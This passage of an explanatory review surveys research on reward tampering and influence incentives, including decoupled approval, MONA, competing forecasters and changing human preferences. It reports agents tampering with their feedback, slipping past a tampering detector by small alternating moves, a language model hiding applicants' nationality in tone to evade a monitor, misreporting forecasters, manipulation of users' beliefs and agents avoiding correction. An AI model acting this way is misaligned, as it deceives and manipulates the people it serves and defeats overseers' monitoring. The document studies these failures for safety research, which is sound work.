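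| Decoupled approval | The process that delivers feedback | Feedback on an action other than the one the agent took |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates counterfactual rewards with a gridworld of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. The user corrects this if the agent visits, but the agent can also change the reward function on its own. An ordinary agent changes it so that both objects earn points, then collects both. A counterfactual agent uses the reward function it predicts it would have if it had gone to the user and stayed there. The user would have corrected the mistake in that case, so the agent collects diamonds.

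In the household, this would mean forecasting the reaction of the owner as they would be if the assistant had only paid the bills. Such an owner can learn from newspapers and friends, which a frozen owner can't. However, the guarantee for counterfactual rewards assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent. This assumption fails for an owner's attitude to risk, because nervous owners move their own money. The agent may also want to learn more about what the user would have chosen, and the paper warns that it might forcefully interrogate them.

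In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. Suppose the supervisor rates plain work 5 and soothing messages 4, but every rating rises by 3 after the agent sends soothing messages. An ordinary agent gets 7 for soothing and 5 for plain work, so it learns to soothe. If a decoupled agent sends soothing messages half the time, the supervisor's ratings average 6.5 for plain work and 5.5 for soothing. Both averages rise by 1.5, so the extra points no longer favor either action.

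The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D building where an agent collects apples. The building stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. One comparison added a penalty on the predicted probability of tampering.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty on predicted tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
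| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| The same, with a penalty on predicted tampering | 2% | 14.4 |

The approval rows use policy gradients, a common way to train agents. Q-learning, another method, gave 26% without decoupling and 12% with it. Switching to approval of single actions produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed most of the remaining problem.

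The penalty failed even though its detector had caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent. The penalized agent learned to alternate between the blocks and move each a little at a time, which got past the detector in 46% of episodes. But when the agent had nothing to gain from tampering, the same penalty reduced tampering from 6% to 2%. A penalty on a prediction may therefore work better alongside a design that removes the incentive than in place of one.

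The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering shifts all feedback by the same amount, but soothing an owner shifts some scores more than others. In the savings example at μ = 10, an owner who hasn't read the articles gives the assistant 5 points for the safe plan and 2 for the loans. An owner who has read them gives 5.5 for the safe plan and 8 for the loans. The assistant would get no credit for the articles, but it would still learn to prefer the loans if more than about 55% of the questions went to owners who had just read the articles.

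### Approval before the outcome

MONA rewards each action with its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which removes the gain from preparing people for a later evaluation. How well this works depends on the size of a step. If the week of articles and the loan form a single step, soothing the owner still increases the assistant's reward. If they are separate steps, the assistant loses 1 point for the articles and gains nothing in return, unless the overseer thinks a calm owner is valuable. Without that approval, the assistant skips the articles, so the owner is still wary at the second step and the assistant chooses the safe plan.

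The overseer also has to judge a plan without seeing how it turns out. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them from the rewritten text alone. In the training data, the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

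Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model evaded the monitor by conveying the applicant's nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio, and that an English applicant with the same figures had very little disposable income. It didn't do this under MONA, but the hidden signals returned when approval was based on the score of a decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The model had learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to make higher-scoring decisions.

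The same trick can work on a forecast of an owner's reaction if a simulated owner reads what the assistant wrote. The result also counts against hindsight feedback, which had made shopping chatbots more truthful. Farquhar and colleagues cite that work but argue that judging actions in advance, combined with other methods to deal with flattery, will be safer for future systems. An overseer who judges before seeing the outcome can fall for a false claim, but waiting for the outcome can lead them to reward a scheme that nobody would have approved.

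Overseers could get help with their judgments, for example from a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without explaining why. The safest overseers approve only what they could have done themselves, which rules out good ideas they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

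### Forecasters that compete

The forecaster has been honest so far, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) considers one that benefits from steering whoever relies on it. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The most accurate single prediction for these patients is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, and most of them then die.

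Asking for a separate forecast for each action doesn't solve this. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and people pick the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, people pick the first action, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely says the first action succeeds only a fifth of the time, people pick the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56.

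Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and give each its own score minus its rival's. If both are honest about the second action, steering people towards it gives each forecaster −0.56 − (−0.56) = 0, the same as before. The decision-maker relies on the more favorable forecast for each action, so one forecaster alone can't make a good action look bad. A forecaster that makes a bad action look better than it is scores worse than an honest rival. Hudson proved that the decision-maker then takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones like this can achieve this result.

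In a toy simulation with eight actions, forecasters trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Competition also removed the habit from models that already had it, and one version of competition did so faster than training in which forecasts could not affect the choice.

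The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Competition between forecasters also doesn't remove the assistant's incentive, because two honest forecasters would agree that the articles reduce the owner's alarm to 0.2, and the assistant would send them. The method could keep a fixed-person forecaster honest, but it can't replace one. It also only weakly rewards honesty about plans that nobody chooses, unless the decision-maker sometimes picks at random among acceptable plans.

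### Correcting for what evaluators believe

A designer could also accept that people will misjudge what an agent did, and correct their feedback afterwards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts with the example of a robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave it a good rating when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designer knows the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, the designer can treat the rating as a rating of grasping.

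In their model, a person's feedback is

Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature)

and the true value is the same sum with the actual strengths. If the designer knows what the person believed, the ratings reveal the value of each feature. Suppose an owner rates their alarm at 1 out of 10 when they believe that 10% of their savings is at risk, and at 5 when they believe it is 50%. If 80% is actually at risk, the designer can infer an alarm of 8, even if a cheerful report left the owner at 1. Concealment then stops paying.

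The inference fails if two features always go together in the owner's mind. If an owner suspects high fees whenever they suspect risk, we can't tell from their ratings which one they mind. Lang and Forré give conditions under which this ambiguity disappears. They also show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can, and they suggest building it from large pretrained AI models. The work is theoretical, with no experiments.

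The correction covers false beliefs about the agent's conduct, but not changes in what people care about. The model treats the value of each feature as fixed. If the articles made the owner mind losses less, the designer would infer the new value from the ratings and treat it as the owner's own.

### Influence as a side effect

An agent can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Suppose the cheerful articles also teach the owner to use the bank's app, which adds 2 points to the task value. An assistant using a fixed-person forecast sends the articles for those points, and the owner still becomes less wary of loans. Everitt and colleagues note that the concept of a control incentive doesn't cover such side effects, even when every optimal policy has them.

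Whether this matters depends on how stable the state is. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if it is robust to actions that aren't aimed at it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. Political views may be fairly stable, since people hold them despite influences from many directions. They would be unstable if the articles people found most interesting also happened to radicalize them. One example can show that a state is unstable, but proving that a state is stable remains an open problem.

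MONA and decoupled approval have the same gap, because a model can learn flattery from its training text and keep using it without any reward. A fixed-person forecast does somewhat better if the description includes how the owner would change. An owner who reads "you will stop minding losses" may be alarmed, and the assistant is then penalized even if the effect was accidental. But someone has to predict that effect and attribute it to the assistant, which brings back the problems of choosing a baseline.

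### Estimating a person who never existed

Path-specific objectives need a combination of conditions that no experiment can produce. Suppose the assistant lends out the savings. The household's finances then affect next month's income, which should count toward the score, and the owner's attitude to risk, which shouldn't. To score the loan, the designer has to combine the finances after the loan with the attitude the owner would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof that experiments can't generally identify such effects beyond a single time step.

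The designer can calculate them in a simulation, or estimate them with extra assumptions. A poor estimate can make the agent aim at the wrong target, for example by treating a cautious owner as a bold one, but it doesn't bring the incentive back as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. The designer must also decide how to divide the world into parts, and must be able to observe beliefs at least partly.

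A fixed-person forecast needs less, because the designer can describe a plan to real owners before anyone carries it out and record their reactions. This measures how owners react to reading about a loss, which may differ from how they would react to having one. Decoupled approval and MONA avoid the calculation by asking a supervisor, who has to be right about the long-term consequences. In the apple experiments, the supervisor was a program that had learned from the true rewards, so the results don't show how well a person would do.

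### People who change

An owner who takes a course in investing may come to accept loans that would have frightened them a year earlier. A fixed-person forecast can reflect new facts, because they appear in the description, but not skills or tastes that take time to develop. Suppose the course would reduce the owner's alarm at the loans from 0.8 to 0.4 whatever the assistant did. At μ = 10, an assistant that predicts the reaction of the owner as they were before the course would score 2 for lending and 5 for the safe account, so it would keep the money in the account. With a policy baseline, it would score 6 for lending and make the loans, which the owner now wants.

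Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that freezing preferences can have worse effects than ignoring progress. In one of their examples, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories he rates it at 100. An AI that maximizes the ratings he gives at each moment soon turns him into a believer. An AI that uses his initial preferences leaves him alone unless he was a believer at the start. In that case, it keeps him a believer and restores his belief if he loses it.

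An AI that uses frozen preferences can also change people, if getting what they want would change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him while he is miserable. The career changes his preferences, whether or not the AI gains from the change. This counts as an influence incentive for Carroll and colleagues, whose definition is broader than the causal one, but as a side effect for Farquhar and colleagues.

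Updating the frozen model occasionally only partly helps, because once Bob is a believer, he will ask to stay one. In the savings example, an assistant that counts next year's score would also gain by soothing its owner just before the update. MONA's short horizon would remove that incentive, but Bob would still ask to stay a believer.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. One judges actions by the preferences a person would have had without the AI, as a policy baseline can. It allows people to develop, but misses any improvement that the AI could bring, such as teaching the owner about investing. It also fails in Derek's case, because his ambition doesn't come from the AI. The most cautious objective permits a plan only if every version of the person that could come about likes it at least as much as inaction. In several of their examples, including Bob's, this permits only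 inaction. They conclude that designers must either accept such caution or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the second approach, letting a person's meta-preferences limit what a system may do to improve their well-being, including how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs. An owner could let an assistant teach them about investing but not try to make them braver. This handles the investing course better than a frozen owner does. But a meta-preference is also a mental state, so an assistant that gained from looser limits would have a reason to try to change it.

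### Minds the agent ignores

An agent with no incentive to influence people's mental states also has no incentive to protect them. If a swindler spends a month winning the owner's trust, an assistant with a path-specific objective has no reason to warn the owner except the money it expects to save. In the guarantee example, the assistant gets its 8 points under the fixed-person forecast as if the owner knew about the guarantee. Telling the real owner would take effort and earn no points, so the owner might be left worrying about a safe loan.

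The designer can restore some of this by including in the description what the assistant failed to do. The earlier owner would then be alarmed to read that the assistant knew about the swindler and kept quiet. But an assistant fails to do countless things each day, and someone has to choose which to list. A separate reward for telling the owner important facts would also help, though it would need the same definition of honest information as exemptions for warnings.

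*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same trade-off for an agent's own reward function. One kind of agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behavior, so it protects its current one from accidental changes but also avoids the user who wants to correct it. Another kind plans as if its reward function would never change, so it allows both the user's corrections and accidental changes. Similarly, a household assistant that gained by preserving its owner's attitude to risk would keep the swindler away, but might also hide the prospectus for the investing course.
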